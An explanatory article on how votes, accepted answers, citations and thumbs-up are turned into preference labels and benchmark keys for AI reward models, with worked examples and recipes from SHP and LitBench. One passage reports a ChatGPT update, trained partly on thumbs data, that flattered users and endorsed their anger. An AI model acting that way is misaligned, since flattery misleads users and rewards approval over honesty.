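# Upvotes, accepted answers and mind-change awards as ground truth for evaluating AI

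## What are platform signals, and why are they used as ground truth?

A platform signal is a mark of approval that people leave on an online platform for their own purposes. Readers upvote answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and software maintainers merge code that strangers have sent them. AI researchers collect these signals in large numbers as a cheap record of which texts people find good. The practice goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which used votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as training labels. Researchers who use a signal this way assume that it tracks the quality they care about.

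In an invented Stack Overflow thread, someone asks how to remove duplicates from a list in the programming language Python while keeping the remaining items in order. Within four minutes, a user suggests turning the list into a set and back, which removes duplicates but can scramble the order. That answer now has a score of 40. Two hours later, another user posts a short loop that copies each item to a new list unless it is already there. The loop works but is slow on long lists. It has a score of 6, and the asker accepted it that evening. A year later, someone adds a one-line solution using Python's dictionaries, which is fast and, in current versions, keeps the order. It has a score of 25.

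According to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), the score is upvotes minus downvotes, and only the author of the question can mark an answer as accepted. Ranking by score puts the set answer first, the dictionary answer second and the loop last, while acceptance puts the loop first and doesn't order the other two. When run, the loop and the dictionary do what the asker wanted and the set does not. The scores also don't establish that readers preferred the set answer to the dictionary answer, because for a year visitors could not have seen both. The thread shows only that each answer drew more approval than disapproval and that the loop was good enough for the asker.

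The construct is the quality a researcher wants to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness. A label is a value attached to an example, such as "the set answer beats the loop", that a model is trained to predict or scored against. The label becomes ground truth when the researcher treats it as correct. Using a platform signal this way changes nothing on Stack Overflow; it is the researcher's decision, and it can be a good or bad one.

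### What the labels are for

One use is to train a reward model, a model that gives higher scores to preferred responses. The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained several reward models on short stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, taking the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the model reads each story separately and gives it a number r, and training minimises

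loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen story leads by 2 points the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by 2 points the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the numbers accordingly. The formula has no term for why people chose a text. Given the scores in the Python thread, a reward model would learn to put the set answer on top.

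Developers often use a reward model to train another model, so the signal ends up influencing outputs that the people who gave it never judged. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, labelled the more heavily cited paper in each pair as the better one, and trained a judge on the pairs. The judge then ranked research ideas that a second model proposed. Nobody had cited those ideas, so citations shaped them only through the judge's guesses.

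Signals also supply the answer key for a benchmark, a fixed test on which researchers compare models. *LitBench* includes a key of 2,480 story pairs. The best off-the-shelf model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with it 73% of the time, and the best reward models trained on Reddit votes reached 78%. These are rates of agreement with r/WritingPrompts voters, after some filtering, so they measure literary judgement only to the extent that the voters' choices reflect it. Keys can also stay in use for a long time. *EnGRICH* (2026) scores newer reward models against the same 2,480 comparisons. A wrong entry in the key lowers the score of every model that gets the item right, whereas random mistakes in training labels partly cancel out over many examples.

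The remaining use is in testing what a system can do or how well people like it. The signal is either the outcome researchers measure or the source of the human baseline with which they compare the AI result. A persuasion test, for instance, can compare a model's arguments with comments from r/ChangeMyView. A company can also count reactions to its own product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small trials that compared versions of ChatGPT partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. For an update in April 2025, the company had also added thumbs data as a reward signal in training. The trial results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks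 several changes combined to cause this, but a trial that counts thumbs is poorly suited to catching a fault that training on thumbs helped to cause.

### Who gives each signal

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call such data "found" judgments, as opposed to "elicited" judgments, which researchers ask for. Their collection holds 317 million found judgments on 2.8 million texts, from jokes to patents. They sort these judgments by who decides: a gatekeeper who accepts or rejects each submission, an expert who picks a few winners from a pool, or a community whose members vote. They count citations as community votes, and accepted answers as gatekeeper verdicts, alongside granted patents and merged code. Treating the asker as a gatekeeper is a little odd, because the asker is the only person in the thread known not to have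 had the answer. The asker also accepts at most one answer and doesn't judge the rest, whereas a patent examiner rules on every application.

The table lists seven signals that recur in AI research. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and GitHub is the site where many pull requests are made.

| Signal | Who gives it | What they see when they give it | What it costs them | What researchers read into it |
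|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote (Reddit, Stack Exchange) | Any reader with voting rights | The text, its author's name and usually its current score | One click | Helpfulness, or the quality of a story or joke |
| Accepted answer | The asker alone | The answers posted so far, and whether one of them worked | A return visit and a click | Correctness, or being the best answer |
| Delta | Any user in the discussion | The comment and the argument around it | A written explanation of what changed | Persuasiveness |
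| Merged pull request | A maintainer of the project | The code, any test results, the discussion and the contributor's name | Time to review, then upkeep of the code | Code quality, engineering skill |
| Star (GitHub) | Any GitHub user | The project's page, including its star count | One click | Quality or popularity of a project |
| Citation | The author of a later paper | The cited paper, or as little as its abstract | A line in the reference list | Impact, scientific taste |
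| Thumbs-up in a chat product | The user who wrote the prompt | One response, normally with no alternative beside it | One click | Satisfaction, helpfulness |

The last column often goes beyond what the platforms say their signals mean. Stack Internal's *Why is voting important?*, the help page of a workplace version of Stack Overflow, tells users to upvote posts that "show research effort and are useful and clear". An upvote therefore combines several qualities, and correctness is not one of those listed. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes a star as a way to find a project again later and as a sign of appreciation, so a star may be a bookmark for something the user has not yet tried.

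The meaning of acceptance has caused confusion on Stack Exchange itself. A user's post there, *Accepted answers*, points out that the label over the tick mark called the accepted answer the best one, while the site's introduction said that accepting an answer does not make it the best. Stack Overflow's current guidance, *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, is closer to the introduction, explaining that acceptance means the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and those who do may not move the tick when a better one arrives, as happened with the dictionary answer in the invented thread. Microsoft gives much the same warning about its question-and-answer site.

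The forum's rule, quoted in The Next Web (2019), lets any user award a delta, whether or not they started the discussion, but requires them to explain the change in their view. Upvotes come with no explanation, so researchers can only guess at the reasons for them.

### Found judgments and hired annotators

The usual alternative is to pay people to compare responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how a buyer finds a vendor, negotiates a contract, agrees on detailed instructions and then receives weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Buyers should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs around $500,000, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. For fiction, Fein and colleagues consider expert judging with a structured rubric reliable,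 but they cite its expense as a reason to look for other methods. By contrast, four researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, which has 385,563 preference pairs from 18 Reddit forums, by scraping public pages.

Platform signals cost little to collect, but they may have two more important advantages. First, the people who produce them can have a stake in the result. The person who asked about Python lists had a program to finish, and a maintainer who merges bad code has to live with it, while an annotator paid to compare the same texts has no such stake. Second, platform users don't know that a researcher is watching, so they can't tailor their choices to what the researcher seems to want. Both advantages vary considerably by signal. Somebody who upvotes a joke has almost nothing at stake, and platform users still act in front of other users. On Stack Overflow, for example,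 an accepted answer earns its author 15 points of public reputation, and the asker gets 2 for accepting it.

Tong and colleagues also argue that citations reflect the verdict of a research community, whereas a few annotators give only their individual preferences. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) lends this some support. It reports that researchers held sharply different preferences about the same pairs of research directions, so a small hired panel could easily misrepresent a field. But such disagreement also makes a field's combined judgment a poor guide to what any particular researcher would choose.

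Paying annotators gives a researcher more control over the judgments. The researcher can specify in the instructions which quality to judge, hide authors and scores, show everyone both answers at the same time, and recruit more people if the first group disagrees. None of this is possible with votes that users cast years ago. Annotators can also judge the outputs of the model being trained, which Lambert regards as important for good results, while most votes on Stack Overflow and Reddit concern text that people wrote. But Lambert lists biases in paid judgments toward long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. In both kinds of data, the preferred response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

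Researchers can use both sources together. Fein and colleagues built their answer key from upvotes, then hired 46 crowd-workers to check whether a reward model trained on Reddit votes could pick the better of two new, machine-written stories.

### Reliability and validity

Whether a signal is good enough is a measurement question. Psychologists have worked on such questions for decades because they too study things they cannot observe directly. Kearns (2026) applies the point to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, noting that people care less about a system's score on a particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics.

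Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If a new group of readers voted on the three Python answers, the set answer (40) would probably beat the loop (6) again. If the scores had been 7 and 6, the order could easily flip. The net score also doesn't show how divided voters were, since a 6 can come from six upvotes or from 46 upvotes and 40 downvotes.

A signal can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is meant to measure. If most visitors to the thread only want to remove duplicates and don't care about order, different groups of visitors will consistently favour the set answer. Their votes are then decent evidence that the answer is useful to passing readers, but poor evidence that it correctly answers the question. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform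 Question Answering* (2023) more cautiously treats upvotes as a measure of usefulness, but acknowledges that people upvote for various reasons and that an answer's position on the page may influence them. The Stanford dataset's documentation also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

Criterion validity is agreement with a better, independent measure of the same construct. The answers in the Python thread can be tested by running each one on a few lists and inspecting the output. Acceptance agrees with the results of that test, but the top score does not. When no test can determine which answer is better, researchers use independent judges. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators who saw only the text chose Stack Overflow's "best" answer 66% of the time on questions with two answers, compared with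 the 50% expected by chance.

External validity concerns whether a result holds beyond the people and material that produced it. The scores in the thread come from programmers who had this problem, could read English and chose to vote. They may not predict what a beginner would find helpful or how readers would respond to an answer written by a model, let alone what makes good medical advice.

Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, which the reviewers defined broadly enough to include criterion validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Designers took all their test items from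 easily available datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. An archive of old forum threads is also easy to get, and it contains the questions people happened to ask and the votes of whoever was reading.

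## How are votes turned into labels for AI?

Reward models usually learn from pairs of texts in which one is marked as better, so researchers have to turn the vote totals of individual texts into comparisons. They must decide which texts to compare, how big a gap in votes counts as a preference, and what to do when one text had longer to collect votes. Different decisions produce different, sometimes opposite, labels from the same thread.

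To illustrate this with the Python thread, suppose that a day after the question appeared, a fourth user recommended a data-analysis library with a ready-made function that removes duplicates and keeps the order. The function works, but the asker would have to install the library. In order of posting, the thread now contains the set answer (four minutes, score 40), the loop (two hours, score 6, accepted), the library answer (one day, score 10) and the dictionary answer (one year, score 25).

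### Combining votes and acceptance

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described an early recipe in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Its researchers rated each answer to a Stack Exchange question as follows:

rating = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

An answer with a negative number of upvotes was rated −1, so "upvotes" must mean upvotes minus downvotes. For each question, the researchers then drew two answers with different ratings and marked the higher-rated one as better, skipping questions that had no such pair. This gave them 5.8 million pairs for training.

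Because of the logarithm, each further point takes about twice as many votes. An answer with 7 votes scores 3, and one with 1,000 votes scores 10. In the Python thread, the set answer's 40 votes and the dictionary answer's 25 both come out as 5, so they tie. The library answer, with 10 votes, and the loop answer, with 6, would also tie at 3, but the asker accepted the loop answer. Acceptance adds one point, about as much as doubling the votes, so the loop answer scores 4 and beats the library answer.

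For Reddit, the researchers paired comments from the same point in a discussion and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They collected 1.1 million training pairs from hand-picked forums, including r/WritingPrompts and r/ChangeMyView. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where they paired a page that someone had apparently vandalised with the version that an editor restored. None of these methods accounts for how long a text had been visible.

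The next step was "binarisation", which turns a comparison into two separate verdicts. If A beat B, the model sees these two pairs instead:

- A with the label "good" beats A with the label "bad".
- B with the label "bad" beats B with the label "good".

Binarisation doubles the number of pairs and changes what their labels mean. The original label meant only that the loop was better than the library answer. After binarisation, the library answer is labelled bad, although it works. The loop is labelled good here, but it would be labelled bad if it were paired with the set answer.

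The researchers meant these labels to prepare a model for further training. They trained a language model on ordinary text, then on the platform pairs, and finally on a much smaller set of pairs for the target task, such as summaries that trained workers had ranked. This last stage is called fine-tuning. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the platform stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. The platform stage also worked badly when the model learned only to tell better texts from worse. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up trivial features such as length. Results improved when they also trained it to imitate the better text in each pair.

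Binary labels transferred to the new tasks better than ranked ones, by an average of about 5 percentage points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. This surprised some of the researchers, because a ranking seems to carry more information. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order and has to unlearn much of it when the new task ranks things differently, while a model trained only to separate good from bad has less to unlearn.

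An experiment tested this idea by giving 676 two-letter symbols an arbitrary ranking, training models on increasingly scrambled versions of it, and then fine-tuning them on the original. More scrambling made the fine-tuning less efficient, and beyond a certain point the earlier training did more harm than good. Binary labels performed about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. The results show that the explanation could be right, though letter pairs are very different from Stack Exchange answers. If it is right, the rough split between good and bad answers carries over to other platforms better than their exact order by votes, which is partly specific to the platform where the votes were cast.

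### Keeping only late winners

Early comments tend to get more votes because more people see them. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) therefore keeps a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score, since it had less time to collect votes. When the earlier comment has the higher score, its lead may come from visibility alone.

The dataset's documentation contradicts itself on this rule. The introduction says that the preferred comment came later, and a data field records how many seconds after the other comment it appeared. But the first selection rule says that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. That wording is almost certainly a mistake. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) also describes the preferred response as the later one, and each record includes both timestamps, so users can check the order. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset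 from the written rule would keep the pairs that the design is supposed to exclude.

The 18 forums each had at least 100,000 subscribers and dealt with questions that have fairly objective answers, from cooking to legal advice. A post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2 (Reddit's count starts at 1). The team excluded edited posts and comments by moderators, by deleted users or by the person who wrote the post. It took at most 50 comments per post so that a few huge discussions would not dominate. To find posts, the team started with each forum's 1,000 highest-scoring ones and searched for similar posts, so the data lean towards popular questions.

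Of the resulting 385,563 pairs, 348,718 are for training, and the rest are split almost equally between validation and testing. All pairs from a post are in the same set, so no test comment appears in the training set.

The timing rule removes the advantage of early comments from the labels, but it also discards the pairs in which an early comment won because it was better. The labels still depend on timing, because the preferred comment in the remaining pairs is nearly always the later one. A model could therefore do well by learning to spot signs of lateness, such as a remark that corrects an earlier reply.

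Stanford reports a test accuracy of 72.8% for SteamSHP-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters that picks the preferred response. According to the model's documentation, *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, this is an average that includes a second dataset, in which people compared machine-written replies. The team tested the model only on the 18,621 of 20,753 examples that it could shorten to fit the input limit. Neither the second dataset nor the exclusion of longer examples seems to affect the result much. Reddit supplied 18,409 of the 20,753 examples, and the Reddit dataset's documentation says to expect 72–73% from a similar model trained and tested on Reddit alone.

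The team got better results by training on less data, using only Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had at least twice the other's score, and no more than five pairs per post. This suggests many narrow wins are close to noise. The documentation recommends reporting accuracy separately for narrow and wide score gaps, because a single average depends heavily on how many easy, wide-gap pairs the test contains.

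### Filtering more strictly

For LitBench, Fein and colleagues adopted Stanford's timing rule and added more filters. They took stories from r/WritingPrompts and removed any with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then formed pairs in which the story with more upvotes was also the later one, and its lead was at least 25% of its own upvotes. A later story therefore needs at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10.

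At this stage the preferred story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs, so a model could have scored well above chance by measuring only length. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until the longer story was preferred in half of them. This may also remove part of a real preference. If readers like longer stories because the characters are better developed, the balanced labels understate that preference.

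The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 pairs from later stories. The same filters produced both sets. The best trained models scored 78%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% without this training. Other large commercial models scored around 70%, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Trained models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached only 72%.

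The untrained models' scores may partly reflect familiarity with Reddit. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions for these models and used the one that worked best for each model family. In three versions, the models had to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and in the other three they had to choose the better-written story.

Fein and colleagues also looked for recognisable qualities that might explain the labels. A simple model that used 32 automatically extracted features predicted the label correctly for 61.2% of held-out pairs. Stories did better if they described a character's inner thoughts or played with the fact that they were stories, and worse if they stayed closely with a first-person narrator. It is encouraging that these are features of the writing, but the 32 features together account for less than half of the trained models' lead over chance.

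To find out whether the filters were worth the lost data, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models, with a billion parameters each, on two larger sets:

| Training set | Pairs | Timing rule | Length balancing | Accuracy levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by upvotes alone | 395,000 | No | No | About 65% |
| Pairs chosen by upvotes and timing | 1.03 million | Yes | No | About 70% |

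The set with the timing rule is probably larger because it kept stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, which the smaller set left out. Models trained on either set levelled off below what the same kind of model achieved with the 43,827 fully filtered pairs. The model trained on 1.03 million pairs also strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

So filtering helped more than having nine or even 23 times as much data, at least on this test. But the test set went through the same filters as the smallest training set, which gives that set an advantage. In the test, early stories never win and long stories win only half the time, so a model that has learned to favour either kind will lose points whether or not readers would agree with it. The experiment shows that the filters make training data match the test, but showing that they bring the labels closer to literary quality would take judgments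 from outside Reddit. The two larger sets also differ in more than the timing rule, so the rule may not explain the whole gap between 65% and 70%.

### One thread, three sets of labels

The four Python answers form six pairs. The table shows which answer each recipe would mark as preferred, assuming the question was popular enough for SHP and each answer includes enough explanation to meet LitBench's minimum length.

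| Pair | Anthropic (2021) | SHP | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set (40) and loop (6, accepted) | Set | No label: set came first | No label: loop has too few votes |
| Set (40) and library (10) | Set | No label: set came first | No label: set came first |
| Set (40) and dictionary (25) | No label: tied at 5 | No label: set came first | No label: set came first |
| Loop (6, accepted) and library (10) | Loop | Library | No label: loop has too few votes |
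| Loop (6, accepted) and dictionary (25) | Dictionary | Dictionary | No label: loop has too few votes |
| Library (10) and dictionary (25) | Dictionary | Dictionary | Dictionary, unless length balancing removes the pair |

Anthropic's recipe and SHP give opposite labels for the loop and the library answer because Anthropic's counts the asker's acceptance, while SHP uses only scores and times. Neither label is wrong, since the loop was good enough for the person with the problem and the library answer later won more approval from other readers. Researchers who want to measure helpfulness have to decide whose view should count, and they make that decision when they choose a formula, even if they never discuss it.

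Only the set answer fails to do what the asker wanted. It wins two pairs under Anthropic's recipe and appears in none of the labels from the other two recipes. Its absence is luck, because the timing rule removed it for being early and popular. If it had arrived last and still reached 40, SHP's labels would have ranked it above all three correct answers. Under SHP's misworded rule, the only pairs left would be three that the set answer wins.

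LitBench's filters leave at most one label from this thread. A forum with over a million stories still has enough labels after this filtering, but a small forum might have very few.

### What training does with a pair

The Bradley–Terry loss introduced earlier rests on a simple assumption about choices. Each text has a hidden value r, and the probability that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the two values:

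P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labelled winner. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* uses the same loss in a slightly different form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss as the basis of the most common objective for reward models.

Suppose a partly trained model gives the loop a score of 1.5 and the library answer a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that people prefer the loop is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The loop is the winner under Anthropic's label, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Under SHP's label, the winner is the library answer, which had a probability of only 27%, so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31.

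Training then adjusts the two values with a push whose strength equals the probability that the model gave to the answer the label marks as worse. With Anthropic's label, the push is 0.27 and widens the gap between the values. With SHP's, it is 0.73, nearly three times as strong, and narrows the gap. Labels that contradict what the model has learned so far therefore have the largest effect, whether the error is in the model or in the data.

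Once a pair has passed the filters, the size of the vote gap doesn't matter, so a lead of 40 to 6 has the same effect as a lead of 14 to 10. The model can still learn degrees of preference, but only from how often similar texts win. If one kind of answer wins 70% of its comparisons with another, the loss is lowest when their values differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would also be 0.85 if everyone preferred the first kind and the recipe mislabeled 30% of the pairs, so no one can tell from the training data whether the audience was divided or the recipe was faulty.

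*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model's raw score should not count as an absolute measure of an answer's worth, and that the Bradley–Terry model is useful mainly because it gives a simple loss function. The scores of two terrible answers can differ much more than those of two excellent ones.

### Vote-based datasets in 2025 and 2026

LitBench appeared in 2025 and is still in use in 2026. *EnGRICH* uses its labelled test pairs as one of seven benchmarks and includes its training pairs in a larger mixture. The model judges each test pair twice, with the order of the stories reversed the second time, because models that judge text often favour one position. This removes the model's position bias but does not change the Reddit labels.

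*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on votes more heavily. It trains a judge to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit, then has the original and modified models write new stories from LitBench prompts. It measures creativity by the win rate, which is how often the judge predicts more upvotes for a modified model's story than for the original model's. Reddit users don't vote on these stories, so the measure depends on the judge's predictions being right for them. It also depends on upvotes being a fair measure of creativity.

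SHP has a successor. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* adds Stack Exchange to Reddit and contains between 1 and 10 million examples.

Researchers build pairs from other signals in much the same way. *IdeaReward* (2026) trains a model to judge research ideas on 19,670 automatically constructed pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs come from citation comparisons, peer reviews, and ideas written or ranked by language models. Such mixtures are now common. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' verdicts, and proposes giving some examples more weight than others in training. The loss treats a pair from a forum vote and a pair from a model's verdict the same way unless the researcher records where each came from.

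## What besides quality decides a vote total?

A vote total depends on how many people saw a text as well as on what they thought of it. In a simple model,

expected score = exposure × (chance of an upvote − chance of a downvote),

where exposure is the number of people who saw the text and could have voted on it. Suppose 1,000 readers see answer A, and 7% of them upvote it while 2% downvote it. The net rate is 5%, so A scores 50. Only 300 readers see answer B, but 11% upvote it and 1% downvote it, a net rate of 10%, and B scores 30. A recipe that goes by score alone labels A as the better answer, although B did twice as well with the people who read it.

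Researchers outside the platform usually can't work out these rates, because public data show the votes but not the readers who looked and moved on. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, estimated them for links on Reddit and on Hacker News, a technology forum, by recording votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks. In the basic version of the model, the average number of votes that link i receives in ten minutes at position j is

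exp(p_j + q_i) = exp(p_j) × exp(q_i).

The first factor represents exposure at that position and the second represents the link's appeal, so this is the simple model in a form researchers can fit to data. They can separate the factors because links move up and down the page, and many links pass through the same position. Stoddard checked the method on an older experiment in which one group of listeners saw songs in random order with no download counts. Stoddard fitted the model using only the other groups, whose lists ranked songs by popularity. It predicted the relative popularity of songs in the random group very well but underestimated the totals.

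Even a perfect measure of exposure wouldn't make vote totals a pure measure of quality, because the chances of an upvote and a downvote depend on more than the text. Readers also see the current score and the author's name, and each reader decides whether to vote at all.

### Time and position

An early answer has more time to collect votes. Platforms also tend to sort by score, so an answer with an early lead appears higher and gets more readers and more votes.

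Stoddard compared Hacker News links that had exactly three upvotes when they entered the main ranking, within 30 minutes of submission. The page where a link started depended mainly on what else was ranked at that moment. Links that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared votes on tied Stack Overflow answers before and after the change. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it was always listed first than when the order was random. This advantage grew with the number of answers on the page.

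The same researchers asked paid workers to pick the best answers to questions about English, with the answers in random order. Without scores, workers favoured answers near the top when they saw eight, but favoured the second when they saw only two, a result the researchers couldn't explain. When the researchers added made-up scores and sorted the answers by them, workers chose the first of two answers 58% of the time. Position bias therefore depends on how the page displays the answers, and no single correction will remove it everywhere.

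*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) covers 3.16 million comments from 11 mental-health forums on Reddit. GPT-4 rated each comment on seven scales, including relevance, clarity and empathy. Earlier comments tended to receive more upvotes, even though those from the first half hour got lower ratings than those from the next half hour. The correlation between a comment's rank by upvotes and its average rating was only about 0.08. Because the ratings all came from GPT-4, the low correlation may partly reflect a difference between how it rates comments and what people in distress value.

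Ye and colleagues also simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and pick at random among the comments posted so far. Early comments did well in the simulation, but not as well as on Reddit. The researchers think position explains the difference. But if most voters arrive while a post is new, the simulation understates the advantage of being early, and position explains less of the difference.

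Posting early doesn't help in every forum. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) reports that later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news, while earlier comments tended to score higher in the other forums it examined.

Scores still contain a good deal of information about what readers like. Stoddard estimated how links would have done with equal exposure and compared this with their actual scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, and mediocre links rarely became top hits. Some of this agreement arises because both numbers come from the same votes. The comparison also covers only links that got a reasonable amount of attention.

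### Herding

A visible score can influence the next vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this in *Social influence bias*, using a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Each new comment was randomly given one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or neither. Random assignment made the three groups of comments equally good on average, so the researchers could attribute later differences between them to the artificial vote.

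The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untreated comment. If 5 in 100 first viewers would upvote an untreated comment, between 6 and 7 would upvote a treated one. The advantage accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. The artificial downvote also attracted more downvotes, but other readers responded with upvotes that cancelled them out. Because only the artificial upvote had a lasting effect, errors of this kind inflate scores instead of averaging out.

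Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the artificial votes attracted more voters and also changed how the same kinds of people voted, which suggests that opinions shifted, at least in part. The team found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in IT, economics, general news or "fun". Votes on programming answers may therefore be less affected by herding, though a test within one topic has fewer comments and could miss a modest effect.

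The site didn't sort comments by popularity, according to the forum post *Meta*, so the extra vote couldn't move a comment up the page, as a vote can on Reddit. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014 that picked a new post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A second program did the same with comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The votes came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded each score and subtracted their own vote.

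| What received the vote | Average effect of one upvote on the final score | Average effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No net effect |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant effect | −37% |

Upvoted posts were also 24.6% more likely than untreated ones to reach a score of 2,000. Glenski and Weninger think the main reason is visibility, since an upvote moves a post up the ranking. Visibility may also explain the large effect of downvotes on comments. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion one downvote can hide a new comment.

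The results for comments are less reliable than those for posts. The paper reports a sample of 128,316 comments in one place and 96,486 in another. In the smaller sample, 35,704 comments received an upvote and 28,952 received nothing, a much bigger difference than chance would produce if each treatment was equally likely. If comments went missing for reasons related to the votes, the groups were no longer comparable.

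Acceptance can influence votes too. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), which analysed 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that an accepted mark appears to change how users judge an answer, especially when a question has many answers. Anthropic's 2021 recipe, which gives an accepted answer a point on top of its votes, may therefore count some of the same approval twice.

### Authors and voters

Stack Exchange shows an author's reputation and badges beside each answer. Good writers earn more of both, so a correlation between badges and votes doesn't prove that badges influence voters. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) therefore uses an instrumental variable, which here is a factor that raises an author's reputation without making the author any better. The factor is the popularity of the questions the author answered in the past, since someone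 who happened to answer a widely read question earns more reputation and badges for the same skill.

Dev and colleagues estimated that gold badges increased votes considerably on three sites, covering English, mathematics and computer use. The estimated effect was 1.6 to 2.2 times what an ordinary regression gave. The reputation score had only a small effect. These estimates assume that answering popular questions is unrelated to ability, which is debatable, since spotting a good question may be part of the skill. The researchers also estimated the effect of each kind of badge separately, although popular questions bring all of them at once. So the evidence that an author's standing affects votes is stronger than the evidence that gold badges in particular do. On Reddit, *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that the author's reputation was not a dominating factor in predicting which comments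 score highly.

Most readers never vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, though its data don't measure this directly. Votes come from the few who cared enough to click, so a text that a small group loves can outscore one that most readers would mildly prefer. Voters also may not have examined the text closely. Dev and colleagues cite earlier research in which most Reddit users had not read the articles they voted on.

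*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested how well Reddit scores match the preferences of people who don't choose what to judge. In an online game, players saw pairs of images from eight Reddit forums and picked the one they preferred before seeing the scores. About 50 people judged each of the 400 pairs. The majority preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of all pairs, and in nearly 90% of pairs where one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other was in the bottom half.

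The researchers believe most players came from Reddit, so a difference in taste between Reddit users and other people probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But the images came from separate posts, which may have appeared years apart. Two comments under the same post have more similar audiences, so their scores may be easier to compare. Agreement was better when the gap in score was wide, which supports Stanford's advice to favour such pairs.

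### What the timing rule leaves

The Stanford dataset and LitBench keep a pair only if the later text has the higher score. If A was posted before B and scored higher, the rule discards the pair. This avoids a wrong label, but the dataset loses a case in which readers clearly preferred B despite its lower score.

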